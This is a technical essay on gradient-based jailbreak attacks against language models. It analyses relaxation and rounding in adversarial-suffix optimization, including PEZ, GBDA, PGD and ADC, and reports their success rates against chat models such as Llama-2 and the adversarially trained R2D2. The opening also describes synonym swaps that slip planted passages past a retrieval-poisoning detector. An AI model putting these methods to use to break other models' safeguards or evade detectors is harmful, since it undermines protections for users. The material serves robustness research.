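NP-hardness also describes how the work needed to solve a problem's worst instances grows as they get larger. A particular model with a fixed vocabulary and a 20-token suffix is a single finite instance, which a heuristic may solve quickly. In Gowda's own experiments, an attacker who replaced words one at a time with synonyms got 80 to 100 percent of the planted passages past the detector, depending on the attack. This took about four or five replacements per passage and had no measurable effect on retrieval.

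A large integrality gap and a hard discrete search can each occur without the other. With the loss $Mx^2$, the gap can be arbitrarily large, but trying both tokens solves the discrete problem. Maximum cut can have no gap and still be hard to solve. Suppose each label can take any value from $-1$ to $+1$, and we keep the formula for the number of edges cut. The formula is linear in each label separately, so moving the labels one at a time to whichever end is better never lowers its value. The relaxed optimum therefore equals the discrete optimum, but finding it is still NP-hard.

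If the gap keeps the loss of every discrete prompt above the success threshold, no future search can break the model on that request. If successful prompts exist but are hard to find, the defender is protected only until someone invents a better search, as happened when GCG improved on AutoPrompt.

### Tighter relaxations

Adding constraints that every discrete solution satisfies can often shrink the gap. Any vertex cover includes at least two vertices of each triangle, so the linear program can require the triangle's three values to add up to at least 2. Adding this constraint for every triangle in a complete graph raises the relaxed value from $n/2$ to $2n/3$. It helps less for other graphs. *No Small Linear Program Approximates Vertex Cover within a Factor 2−ε* (2015) notes that the worst-case ratio remains 2 even with a constraint of this type for every odd cycle, and proves that no polynomial-size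 linear program can bring it below 2 by a fixed amount. Kothari, Meka and Raghavendra later strengthened this kind of bound, according to *A Tight Approximation Algorithm for the Cluster Vertex Deletion Problem* (2020). For both vertex cover and maximum cut, a linear program with a ratio below $2 - \varepsilon$ must have a size of at least $2^{n^\delta}$, where $\delta$ depends on $\varepsilon$. The semidefinite program for maximum cut achieves a ratio of about 1.14 at a modest size, so the gap depends on the kind of relaxation as well as on the problem.

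A more systematic method adds joint variables to the relaxation. Besides the mixture's weights for single tokens, it uses a weight for each pair of tokens at each pair of positions, such as 0.2 for "token $a$ at position 3 and token $b$ at position 7", and requires the pair weights to add up to the single weights. This excludes some impossible combinations but not all. For example, with three positions and two tokens, the pair weights can still describe a prompt in which all three positions hold different tokens, although at least two must hold the same one. Adding weights for triples excludes this case. The number of weights rises steeply with the size of the vocabulary. For a 20-token suffix and 32,000 tokens, the mixture has 640,000 weights. Pairs add about 195 billion, which would take up almost 800 gigabytes at four bytes each, and triples add about 37 quadrillion. A transformer also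 accepts only one vector per position and has no input for pair weights, so using them would require rewriting or bounding its loss in terms of them.

The sum-of-squares hierarchy combines joint variables with semidefinite constraints and becomes tighter at each level. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), written before the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, called a relaxation based on this hierarchy one of the strongest candidates for refuting the conjecture. The new hardness results imply that no fixed level can beat the Goemans–Williamson ratio on all graphs, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. For prompts, a relaxation would have no gap if it had one weight for each complete 20-token suffix and minimized the weighted average of their losses. But it would need $10^{90}$ weights and the loss of every suffix, and the lowest of those losses could be found without a relaxation.

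## When rounding is guaranteed to keep an attack working

A relaxation with one weight for every complete suffix has no gap, because its loss is an average over real prompts, and at least one of those prompts has a loss no higher than the average. An attacker can keep this property with 640,000 weights instead of $10^{90}$ by drawing tokens at random, with a separate probability distribution for each of the 20 positions. Rounding is also guaranteed to keep an attack working if the loss is concave in each position, or if it changes slowly enough between the relaxed prompt and real tokens. For language models, the average takes too much computation to find exactly, the loss is very unlikely to be concave, and the proven limits on its rate of change are far too weak to use.

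### The average loss of sampled prompts

Let $p_i(a)$ be the probability of token $a$ at position $i$, and let the attacker draw the tokens at the $L$ positions independently. The expected loss of the resulting prompt is

$$F(p) = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)] = \sum_{x \in D} \mathcal{L}(x) \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i(x_i).$$

Putting probability 1 on one token per position gives a discrete prompt, and $F$ then equals that prompt's ordinary loss, so minimizing $F$ is a relaxation. The minimum of $F$ is exactly $v_D$, so every value of $F$ is an upper bound on $v_D$, which an arbitrary relaxation does not guarantee.

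To find a prompt that meets the bound, the attacker can fix the positions one at a time, a procedure called the method of conditional expectations. It works because $F$ is linear in the probabilities at each position:

$$F(p) = \sum_a p_i(a)\, F(p \mid x_i = a),$$

where $F(p \mid x_i = a)$ is the average loss once position $i$ holds token $a$. Since $F(p)$ is a weighted average of these numbers, at least one of them is no higher than $F(p)$. The attacker fixes that token and moves on to the next position. When every position holds a token, the loss is at most the average at the start.

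For example, a prompt with two positions and two possible tokens might have losses of 4 for $aa$, 1 for $ab$, 3 for $ba$ and 6 for $bb$. If all four prompts are equally likely, the average loss is 3.5. Fixing the first token to $a$ lowers the average to 2.5, while $b$ would raise it to 4.5. After $a$, the loss is 4 if the second token is $a$ and 1 if it is $b$, so the attacker picks $b$.

This happens to be the best of the four prompts, but the method only guarantees a loss of at most 3.5. An attacker who starts with the second position gets an average of 3.5 for either token, and if they choose $a$, they end up with $ba$, which has a loss of 3. Gradient descent on $F$ can also get stuck at $ba$, because moving a little probability away from either token raises the average. So although $F$ has no integrality gap, trying to minimize it can still leave a search error.

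Picking the most probable token at each position has no such guarantee. If $b$ has a probability of 0.6 at both positions, the average loss is 3.76, but the most probable tokens form $bb$, whose loss is 6. The method of conditional expectations would again find $ab$.

All of this holds for any loss, including a language model's, but the sum in $F$ has $32{,}000^{20}$ terms, and fixing the first token still leaves $32{,}000^{19}$ prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues explain that conditional expectations are easy to compute only for objectives with special structure, such as those used to find large cliques in graphs. Those objectives are sums over pairs of vertices, and for independent choices the average of a product is the product of the averages. A language model's loss has no such formula, so the attacker has to estimate the averages by sampling.

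With 100 sampled prompts for each token at each position, rounding would take 64 million calls to the model, 640 times the 100,000 calls of a typical discrete attack. If the attacker first narrows each distribution to ten tokens, 20,000 calls are enough. But the estimates are noisy, so a choice that seems to lower the average may raise it, and the guarantee is no longer certain.

Lowering $F$ before rounding also requires sampling. The usual method draws prompts, measures their losses and shifts probability toward those with lower losses. Wang and colleagues warn that gradients estimated this way are known for their high variance. *JANUS* (2026), an attack on text-to-image models, keeps the problem small by optimizing a single number, the weight used to mix two distributions of prompts. It first builds one distribution close to a harmful request and one close to a harmless version, then learns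 the weight from sampled prompts, using only the system's outputs. Geisler and colleagues also use sampling in their judge-based attack, but they average over the model's answers to one prompt, so a low average doesn't guarantee that rounding will work.

The attacker can also draw complete prompts and keep the best one. This is randomized rounding, which Raghavan and Thompson introduced in 1987. Since the token-forcing loss is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often a draw can fail:

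$$P(\mathcal{L}(x) > \tau) \le \frac{F(p)}{\tau}.$$

With an average loss of 0.1 and a threshold of 1.0, at least 90 percent of the draws succeed. With an average of 0.9, as few as 10 percent may succeed, but 44 independent draws still have a 99 percent chance of including a success. Once the average exceeds the threshold, the inequality guarantees nothing, because every prompt could have the same loss, such as 1.5, and fail.

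### The loss of an averaged embedding

Raghavan and Thompson worked with linear programs, for which the value of a fractional solution equals the average value of the draws. An attacker who optimizes token mixtures for a language model can't rely on this. The network receives one averaged embedding per position, so the attacker minimizes the loss of the average,

$$G(p) = \mathcal{L}(p_1 W, \dots, p_L W),$$

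where $p_i W$ is the average of the token embeddings with weights $p_i$.

$F$ and $G$ use the same weights and agree on every discrete prompt, but their values can differ widely on mixtures of tokens. In the two-token example with the loss $Mx^2$, an equal mixture gives $G = 0$ but $F = M$. A low value of $G$ therefore doesn't imply that any draw from the mixture will succeed, so $G$ can't replace $F$ in Markov's inequality.

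Attackers use $G$ because one forward pass through the network gives its exact value and one backward pass gives its gradient. The gradient of $F$ would be more informative. Its entry for token $a$ at position $i$ is the average loss with that token in place, so at a discrete prompt the entries are the true losses of all 640,000 single-token swaps. GCG estimates these losses from the gradient of $G$ because computing them all would take too much computation.

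An attacker can minimize $G$ and check $F$ afterward. Testing 100 prompts drawn from the final mixture takes 100 calls, and any prompt that scores below the threshold is a working attack. If they all fail, the cause may be a gap between $F$ and $G$ at that mixture, and another mixture may still lead to a good prompt. Attacks based on the Gumbel-softmax trick optimize random mixtures that lie close to single tokens, which brings $F$ and $G$ closer together but does not make them equal.

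### Entry-wise concavity

Wang and colleagues looked for a condition under which an attacker, or anyone else with a discrete problem, could round without computing averages. Their variables are binary, such as whether to include a vertex in a set, and the relaxation lets each take any value from 0 to 1. They call a function $h$ entry-wise concave if

$$\gamma h(X) + (1-\gamma) h(X') \le h(\gamma X + (1-\gamma) X')$$

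for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 and every two points $X$ and $X'$ that differ in only one entry. In other words, the function never dips below a straight line when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. This is weaker than ordinary concavity. The product $xy$, for example, is linear in $x$ and linear in $y$, so it qualifies, but along the diagonal $x = y$ it becomes $x^2$, which curves upward.

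The procedure rounds the variables one at a time, in any order. For each one, it evaluates the relaxed loss at 0 and at 1, with the other variables unchanged, and keeps the value with the lower loss. By concavity, the current loss is at least a weighted average of the losses at 0 and 1, so the lower of those can't exceed it. No step therefore raises the loss, and the final discrete solution is no worse than the relaxed one.

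Theorem 1 in their paper also covers constraints. The relaxed objective is $f_r + \beta g_r$, where $f_r$ is the cost, $g_r$ is a penalty of at least 1 for every discrete solution that breaks the constraint, and $\beta$ is larger than the cost of any valid solution. If both functions are entry-wise concave and the relaxed objective is below $\beta$, rounding gives a valid solution whose cost is at most the relaxed value. A jailbreak attacker could use such a penalty to require that the prompt survive conversion to text, but would need an entry-wise concave formula for the penalty.

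Vertex cover shows how the choice of relaxation removes the gap. Wang and Li (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Needs Meta Learning*, minimize

$$\sum_i x_i + \beta \sum_{ij \in E} (1 - x_i)(1 - x_j),$$

where each edge $ij$ without a chosen end adds a penalty of $\beta$. The formula is linear in each variable. For the complete graph on ten vertices, the linear program reached only 5 by setting every variable to one half. With $\beta = 11$, the same choice now costs about 129, and the relaxed optimum is 9, the size of the smallest cover. But Wang and Li describe the landscape of objectives like this one as extremely non-convex, so the difficulty has moved from rounding to search.

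The condition needs a small change for tokens. The 32,000 weights at a position must add up to 1, so an attacker can't change one weight by itself. The natural unit is the whole position, and the condition becomes

$$G(\dots, p_i, \dots) \ge \sum_a p_i(a)\, G(\dots, a, \dots).$$

The loss with a mixture at position $i$ must be at least the weighted average of the losses with each token there, whatever mixtures the other positions hold. The proof then works as before. At each position, the attacker tries every token with nonzero weight in the mixture and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This takes at most 640,000 calls for a 20-token suffix, or 1,000 if each mixture contains 50 tokens. Under this condition, the relaxed optimum over mixtures would equal $v_D$, so the gap would be zero.

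The loss $Mx^2$ violates the condition, since the equal mixture has a lower loss than either token. The flipped loss $M(1 - x^2)$ satisfies it, since the mixture has a loss of $M$ and both tokens have a loss of 0.

No useful language model can satisfy the condition for free vectors. A concave function on the whole space is either constant or falls without limit in some direction. The token-forcing loss can't fall below zero, so it would have to be constant in each position, and the prompt would have no effect on it.

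This argument doesn't apply to mixtures, because the set of mixtures is bounded, but the form of the loss still gives reason to doubt that it is concave. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. For one target token, the loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, minus the target's score. As a function of the scores, this is convex, not concave.

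A model with three possible outputs shows how a mixture of tokens can have a lower loss than any single token. Suppose the target always has a score of 0. Token $a$ gives the two competing outputs scores of $10$ and $-10$, and token $b$ gives them $-10$ and $10$. With either token alone, one competitor dominates and the loss is about 10. If the scores depend linearly on the mixture, mixing the tokens equally cancels their effects on the competitors, so all three scores are 0 and the loss is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A real network's scores are not linear in its input, so its loss can curve either way, but nothing in ordinary training makes it curve downward in every position. When this condition is violated, rounding may still work, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

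Wang and colleagues compared networks with and without the property on a problem in approximate computing, where the task is to decide which operations in a small circuit should run on imprecise hardware. They trained networks to predict the circuit's error, minimized the prediction over fractional choices, and rounded. These are the average results with five or so percent as the best achievable error:

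| Network that predicts the error | Predicted, before rounding | Predicted, after rounding | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.41 | 9.31 | 6.98 |
| Entry-wise concave | 6.75 | 5.22 | 6.21 |
| Linear in each variable | 6.67 | 5.19 | 6.17 |

The unrestricted network allowed the lowest relaxed value but led to the worst circuit. An attacker who ranks relaxed prompts by their loss could similarly choose one that works poorly after rounding.

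Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the relaxation alone by searching for large cliques in graphs. They took an objective that is linear in each variable and replaced every variable $x$ with $\sin(9\pi x/2)$, which leaves the values at 0 and 1 unchanged but makes the objective oscillate between them. On graphs from Twitter, the average size of the cliques they found fell from 93 to 77 percent of the maximum, although the discrete problem was the same.

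Wang and colleagues could choose the form of their networks, but a jailbreak attacker has to take the target model as it is. The attacker could train a concave substitute to imitate the target's loss on discrete prompts. Theorem 1 would then apply to the substitute, but its proof assumes that the substitute matches that loss exactly on discrete prompts. Requiring concavity can also make the substitute less accurate. In a circuit-design problem with complicated interactions, the networks that were linear in each variable fitted so badly that Wang and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

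By Theorem 2 in the same paper, every function of binary variables has a relaxation that is linear in each variable. For tokens, this relaxation is the expected loss $F$, so computing it still requires averaging over $10^{90}$ prompts.

### A limit on how fast the loss changes

Rounding is also safe if the loss can't rise much over the distance that the vectors have to move. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ changes its value by at most $Kd$. If the loss has this property, and rounding moves a relaxed prompt $z$ to the discrete prompt $x$, then

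$$\mathcal{L}(x) \le \mathcal{L}(z) + K \lVert x - z \rVert.$$

Suppose the relaxed loss is 0.1, the success threshold is 1.0 and the rounding distance is 0.5. The loss can rise by 0.9 before the attack fails, so the guarantee requires $K$ to be at most $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. The rounding distance covers the whole suffix, so if each of 20 positions moves by 0.5, the total is $0.5\sqrt{20}$, or about 2.2, and $K$ can be at most about 0.4.

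These numbers depend on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying the embedding table by 10 and dividing the next layer's input by 10 leaves the model's behavior unchanged. It also makes all distances 10 times as large and $K$ a tenth as large, so only the product of a distance and $K$ matters.

Certified image classifiers rely on a similar inequality. If a classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant $K$, its decision can't change until the image has moved by at least the winning score's lead divided by $K\sqrt{2}$ (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Ordinary networks have large constants. In a test of one image on ResNet-56, an ordinary network, the winning score's lead fell from 10.2 to 0 over a distance of about 0.07, which implies a constant of at least 100. Training can keep the constant at 1 for convolutional networks, but Brau and colleagues know of no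 transformer with certificates of comparable size.

The main obstacle is attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. Each output is a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, and the weights depend on products of the vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

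A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose three positions hold the numbers $0$, $R$ and $-R$, and the attention score of two positions is the product of their numbers. The position holding 0 has a score of 0 with all three, so it weights them equally and outputs 0. If its input increases slightly, its score with $R$ rises and its score with $-R$ falls, so the average moves toward $R$. The output changes $(1 + 2R^2)/3$ times as fast as the input, which is 67 times for $R = 10$ and about 6,700 times for $R = 100$. No single $K$ bounds this rate for every $R$, so the margin argument gives no guarantee when free vectors can have any length and reach attention unscaled.

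Mixtures of token embeddings have limited length, and most transformers rescale vectors before attention. On a bounded set, attention does have a finite constant, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the bound grows with both the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived such a bound for the kind of attention that chat models use, in which each position sees only earlier ones:

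$$K \le \sqrt{3}\,\lVert V \rVert \left( \lVert A \rVert^2 R^4 (n+1) + n \right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $R$ limits the length of each vector, $A$ is the matrix that produces the attention scores, and $V$ transforms the vectors that attention averages. For large $n$, the bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

Castin and colleagues' measurements on BERT and GPT-2 imply that $\lVert A \rVert R^2$ is at least in the hundreds. If it is 100, $\lVert V \rVert = 1$ and the text has 100 tokens, the bound for one attention head is about 1,700. The sensitivity on real text was less extreme. In BERT, it grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so a text 100 times longer would make it about three times as large, compared with ten times under $\sqrt{n}$ growth. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because the vectors were larger in longer texts.

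The simplest way to bound the whole model is to multiply its layers' constants. If each of 32 layers can at most double a difference, the product is $2^{32}$, or about 4 billion. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the bound small by restricting the weights throughout training. Their transformer with 145 million parameters correctly predicted 21 percent of tokens in internet text when they held its bound below 10. To match the unrestricted baseline's 39.4 percent, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

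Newhouse and colleagues measured sizes by root mean square, so these bounds aren't directly comparable with the 1.8 in the example, but $10^{264}$ is too large to be useful in any units. With a constant that large, the inequality guarantees something only if the relaxed prompt is already practically discrete. The true constant is probably far smaller, since they found that the model's activations stayed far from the worst case. But measuring typical values on ordinary text doesn't prove a smaller bound, which a guarantee would need.

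The inequality needs only a bound on how fast the loss changes along the straight line from the relaxed prompt to the rounded one, which may be much smaller than a bound for all inputs. An attacker could measure the gradient at points along that line, but the loss might change faster between them. Running the rounded prompt once to measure its loss also takes less compute than measuring those gradients.

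When rounding fails, the increase in loss gives a lower bound on $K$. If the loss rises from 0.3 to 2.0 over a distance of 0.5, any valid $K$ must be at least 3.4. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* found that moving the optimized vector to the nearest token typically returned the attack loss to its level before optimization. Adding random noise to the vector during optimization, which should favor regions where the loss changes slowly, didn't fully prevent this increase.

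A short rounding distance doesn't guarantee that an attack will keep working either. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, slightly changed the embeddings of harmful requests without adding a suffix. On four open chat models, 72 to 79 percent of the altered requests produced answers that two judge models both considered harmful. Every altered vector was still closest to its original token, so rounding returned the original request word for word. Rounding therefore undid the attack, unless the models already complied with most of the plain requests.

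An attacker can obtain a known Lipschitz constant by adding noise to the model's input. Brau and colleagues describe randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every input coordinate. If $q$ is the attack's success probability under this noise and $\Psi$ is the normal distribution function, then $\Psi^{-1}(q)$ has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ for any model, including one with attention. For example, if a relaxed prompt succeeds under noise 99 percent of the time, and both $\sigma$ and the rounding distance are 0.5, then the rounded prompt succeeds under the same noise at least about 91 percent of the time.

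But in a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, noise of this size has a typical length of 32 at each position, which is 64 times the rounding distance. Few attacks are likely to keep working under that much noise. Even if one did, the 91 percent would apply to noisy copies of the rounded prompt, which are not made of tokens. The rounded prompt itself is a single point and could still fail.

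## The rounding schemes used against language models

No usable rounding guarantee covers a language model's loss, so attackers round without one and test the result. The published schemes all use gradient descent on vectors or token weights, but they differ in how they push the solution toward single tokens and how often they round.

### Rounding once, at the end

An attacker who has optimized free vectors can replace each one with the token whose embedding is closest. If the attacker has optimized mixtures of tokens instead, they can keep the token with the largest weight at each position. Hu, Yu and colleagues note in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024) that this token's one-hot vector is also the closest to the vector of weights. But its embedding may not be the closest to the mixture's embedding.

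Suppose tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 5 and 9, and one position has the weights $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$. The model receives

$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 9 = 4.$$

Token $a$ has the largest weight, but its embedding is at a distance of 4 from this vector. The nearest embedding is $b$'s, at a distance of 1. If the loss function is $(x-4)^2$, the loss is 0 for the mixture, 16 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The nearest token is the better choice here, but a different loss function could easily reverse that.

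With the weights $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, the model receives 0.14 and both rules pick $a$. Rounding raises the loss only from 14.9 to 16 because the vector was already close to a real token, but that token is still a bad choice. Concentrating the weights makes the relaxed loss a better predictor of the loss after rounding, but it doesn't make either loss low.

Without extra constraints, gradient descent usually ends at weights more like the first example. Hu and colleagues found that the optimized weights were mostly spread over many tokens and that the loss rose sharply when they rounded them. Free vectors have the same problem. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024), Chacko, Biswas and colleagues added nearest-token rounding to the end of Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack. The resulting text succeeded on 5 percent of requests to Llama-2.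 They don't report how often the model answered the same requests without a suffix, so the attack may not have caused some of these successes.

### Projecting before every evaluation

Rounding to the nearest token after every gradient step can prevent the search from moving at all. Suppose the only tokens are at 0 and 1, the search starts at 0, and each step moves the vector by 0.1. The nearest token to 0.1 is still the one at 0, so rounding undoes every step.

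PEZ, a method from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoids this by keeping a continuous copy of the prompt. Each step has three parts:

1. Replace each vector in the copy with its nearest token embedding.
2. Run the model on these tokens and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Apply the gradient to the continuous copy, without rounding it.

In the example, the copy moves to 0.1, then 0.2, and reaches 0.6 after the sixth step, when the prompt switches to the other token. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on networks whose weights can take only a few values. Researchers had found that storing continuous weights and rounding them only when they were used produced better networks than rounding the stored weights after each step.

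PEZ computes the loss only on real tokens, so a run gives no estimate of the relaxed optimum $v_R$. Its weakness is in the third step. The gradient describes how the loss changes near the current tokens, but PEZ applies it to a copy that may be some distance away. If the gradient at 1 points back toward 0, the copy will drift back, and the prompt can alternate between the two tokens without settling. The original algorithm returns the tokens nearest to the copy at the end of the run. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) used a version that returns the best prompt from the whole run.

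Wen and colleagues designed PEZ largely to find text that describes a picture. They optimized prompts against CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, and then gave the prompts to an image generator. On pictures from the LAION dataset, eight-token PEZ prompts produced images with an average similarity of 0.70 to the originals. Free vectors of the same length scored 0.41, although the generator used the same text encoder as CLIP. An advantage on the optimized loss needn't carry over to a different measure. On chat models, PEZ failed the exact-string test that GCG mostly passed.

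### Sampling from a distribution

Another approach is to optimize a probability distribution over tokens at each position and then draw prompts from it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to find inputs that make translation models produce extremely long outputs. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) applied it to transformers that classify text, in an attack called GBDA.

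The difficulty is that drawing a token is a jump, and a jump has no gradient. GBDA replaces it with a Gumbel-softmax sample, a random mixture close to a single token. If token $j$ has probability $p_j$, its weight in the sample is

$$\tilde{p}_j = \frac{\exp((\log p_j + g_j)/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\log p_v + g_v)/T)},$$

where each $g_j$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $T$ is the temperature. The token with the largest weight is then an exact random draw from the probabilities $p$, and $T$ determines how much weight the other tokens keep. For the probabilities $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$ and the noise values $0.1$, $1.2$ and $-0.3$, a temperature of 1 gives the mixture $(0.25, 0.65, 0.10)$. At a temperature of 0.1, the same noise puts more than 99.9 percent of the weight on the second token.

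GBDA runs the model on these mixtures and adjusts the probabilities to lower the average loss. This average approaches the expected loss $F$ of real prompts only as the temperature approaches zero, so the guarantee for a low $F$ doesn't apply to a low average. Guo and colleagues warn that some draws may fail even after the optimization succeeds, so they drew up to 100 texts per input and stopped at the first one the model misclassified. The attack reduced the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1 to 2.5 percent. An earlier attack that searched over word replacements reduced it to 10.6 percent.

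A low temperature makes each sample nearly one-hot, but as Geisler and colleagues point out, it doesn't concentrate the underlying distribution. Suppose each of 20 positions has three candidate tokens with probabilities $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$. Every sample may be close to a sequence of real tokens, yet the most likely prompt comes up only once in about 90 million draws. With $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ at each position, it comes up 67 percent of the time. A spread-out distribution does no harm if many combinations of tokens work, which is probably common when the goal is any wrong label from a classifier. Far fewer combinations may work when the goal is to make a chat model open with one exact phrase.

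### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues' projected gradient descent (PGD) optimizes the token weights without random samples. A gradient step usually produces weights that are negative or don't sum to 1. PGD then moves them to the nearest valid mixture by subtracting the same number from every weight and setting any negative results to zero. For example, subtracting 0.2 turns $(0.9, 0.5, -0.1)$ into $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$. This removes the third token from the mixture, which is useful because a mixture of few tokens is closer to a single real token.

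PGD then limits how far the weights can spread. It measures this with the Gini index,

$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

which is 0 for a single token and approaches 1 for an equal mixture of very many. The weights $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$ have an index of 0.66, and $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ have 0.04. If the limit is 0.3, the mixture $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$ is too spread out, with an index of 0.42. PGD moves it directly away from the equal mixture of its two tokens until it reaches about $(0.82, 0.18, 0)$. With more tokens, this move can produce negative weights again, and correcting those can push the index back over the limit. A single projection therefore doesn't guarantee the limit, but repeating it at every step eventually enforces it.

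The PGD pseudocode has the comparison backwards, so an implementation that follows it as printed would leave $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$ unchanged and spread out mixtures that are already concentrated.

PGD also rounds to the largest weights at every step and keeps the best discrete prompt. In their later paper on judge-based attacks, Geisler and colleagues say they also adjust the strength of the entropy projection according to the difference between the relaxed and rounded losses. This difference indicates when the relaxed loss has become a poor guide to real tokens, but it can't be used to measure the integrality gap. If the search goes too long without finding a better rounded prompt, PGD restarts from the best one so far or from a prompt that worked for another request.

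Geisler and colleagues compared three attacks on Vicuna, using the refusal-phrase rule to decide which ones succeeded:

| Attack | Success after 60 seconds per request | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

These results mostly show that PGD is fast, since GCG also breaks Vicuna on nearly every request given enough time. The comparison may also favor PGD somewhat because Geisler and colleagues tuned it on Vicuna with half of the 100 test requests, although they tuned GBDA similarly.

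PGD and GBDA run at almost the same speed, so the difference in their results must come from the method. In an ablation, turning off both the entropy projection and a feature that varies the suffix length raised PGD's average loss only from 0.078 to 0.092, with standard errors of around 0.01. Geisler and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement over GBDA comes from optimizing the token weights directly. For one request to Falcon, another chat model, the projections reduced the number of tokens with nonzero weight from about 65,000 to 10 per position, which still leaves $10^{20}$ possible prompts across 20 positions.

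Their later paper used a judge model and again reported an 87 percent success rate on Vicuna, but whether PGD beat GCG depended on the target model. On Llama 3, PGD succeeded on 57 percent of requests and GCG on 35 percent, while on Llama 2, PGD succeeded on 17 percent and GCG on 32 percent.

### The relaxation as a source of proposals

When an attack tests a rounded prompt at every step, the relaxation only has to produce candidates worth testing. At 28.2 steps per second, PGD produces about 1,700 candidates per request in a minute, and the model scores each one as real tokens. A success therefore proves that the model is vulnerable, however large the integrality gap is.

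A failed attack shows only that the prompts it tested did not jailbreak the model. A large gap between the relaxed and rounded results makes failure more likely, because the gradient then leads toward mixtures of tokens that no real prompt resembles.

Testing the rounded prompt after every step takes one extra run of the model each time. Geisler and colleagues note that a gradient update may leave the rounded prompt unchanged, whereas every candidate in GCG differs from the current prompt by one token. If the weights on three tokens are $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$, moving 0.03 from the first token to the second is enough to change the rounded prompt. If they are $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, it takes a move of almost 0.49. Concentrating the weights early therefore helps the relaxed loss predict how the rounded prompts will perform, but the attack may produce the same prompt repeatedly and try fewer prompts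 than if the weights stayed spread out.

### Sparsity that follows the target tokens

Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Constrained Optimization (ADC), the method of Hu and colleagues, lets the search itself decide when to concentrate the weights. It starts from random mixtures of the whole vocabulary. After each gradient step, it keeps only the $S$ largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The number it keeps is

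$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens that the model mispredicts}).$$

With 11 mispredicted tokens, $S$ is about 60,000, more than the number of tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary, so it imposes no constraint. With five mispredicted, each position can mix 148 tokens, and with two, about seven. Once the model predicts every target token correctly, $S$ is 1 and every position holds a single token.

Because $S$ is rarely a whole number, ADC keeps different numbers of tokens at different positions. With one mispredicted token, $S$ is 2.72, so in a 20-token suffix ADC keeps three tokens at 14 random positions and two at the other six. Hu and colleagues also describe $S$ as the exponential of the loss, which would make it shrink more smoothly. Their example of $S = 1.2$ fits only the loss-based definition, because no whole number of errors gives that value.

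This schedule makes the last rounding step small but doesn't ensure that the attack reaches that step. Cutting a mixture from seven tokens to three can raise the loss and make the model mispredict more of the target. $S$ then grows again, and the search could go back and forth without ever reaching single tokens. ADC therefore also rounds at every step and stops as soon as a rounded prompt jailbreaks the model.

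Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive schedule with a fixed number of tokens per position. The table gives success rates on 520 harmful requests:

| Tokens kept per position | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

Keeping one token throughout resembles rounding after every gradient step, and it does poorly on both models. Keeping three works well on Vicuna but never on Llama-2. The Llama-2 results suggest that the search settled on mixtures of three tokens that stopped working when only the token with the largest weight was kept.

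GCG succeeded on 53.8 percent of the same requests to Llama-2, with slightly more compute than ADC. On Vicuna and Zephyr, another open chat model, GCG already reached 99.4 and 98.1 percent, so ADC had little room to improve on it. ADC did worse than GCG at making Llama-2 produce an exact string, succeeding in 32.6 percent of cases against GCG's 41.3. Hu and colleagues found that ADC slows down once the loss is low. They built a combined version, ADC+, which runs ADC first and then a short GCG search starting from ADC's best tokens. ADC+ produced the exact string in 75.4 percent of cases.

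Hu and colleagues' most striking result is on R2D2, a version of Zephyr adversarially trained to resist attacks of this kind. On 200 requests, GCG and AutoPrompt both succeeded 0.0 percent of the time, while the new method succeeded 26.5 percent of the time. The introduction credits this result to ADC, but the table reporting it labels the method ADC+, which ends with a GCG search, so the successful prompts may have come from that search. GCG had failed on this model from its usual starting point, which suggests that the relaxed search found a much better one.

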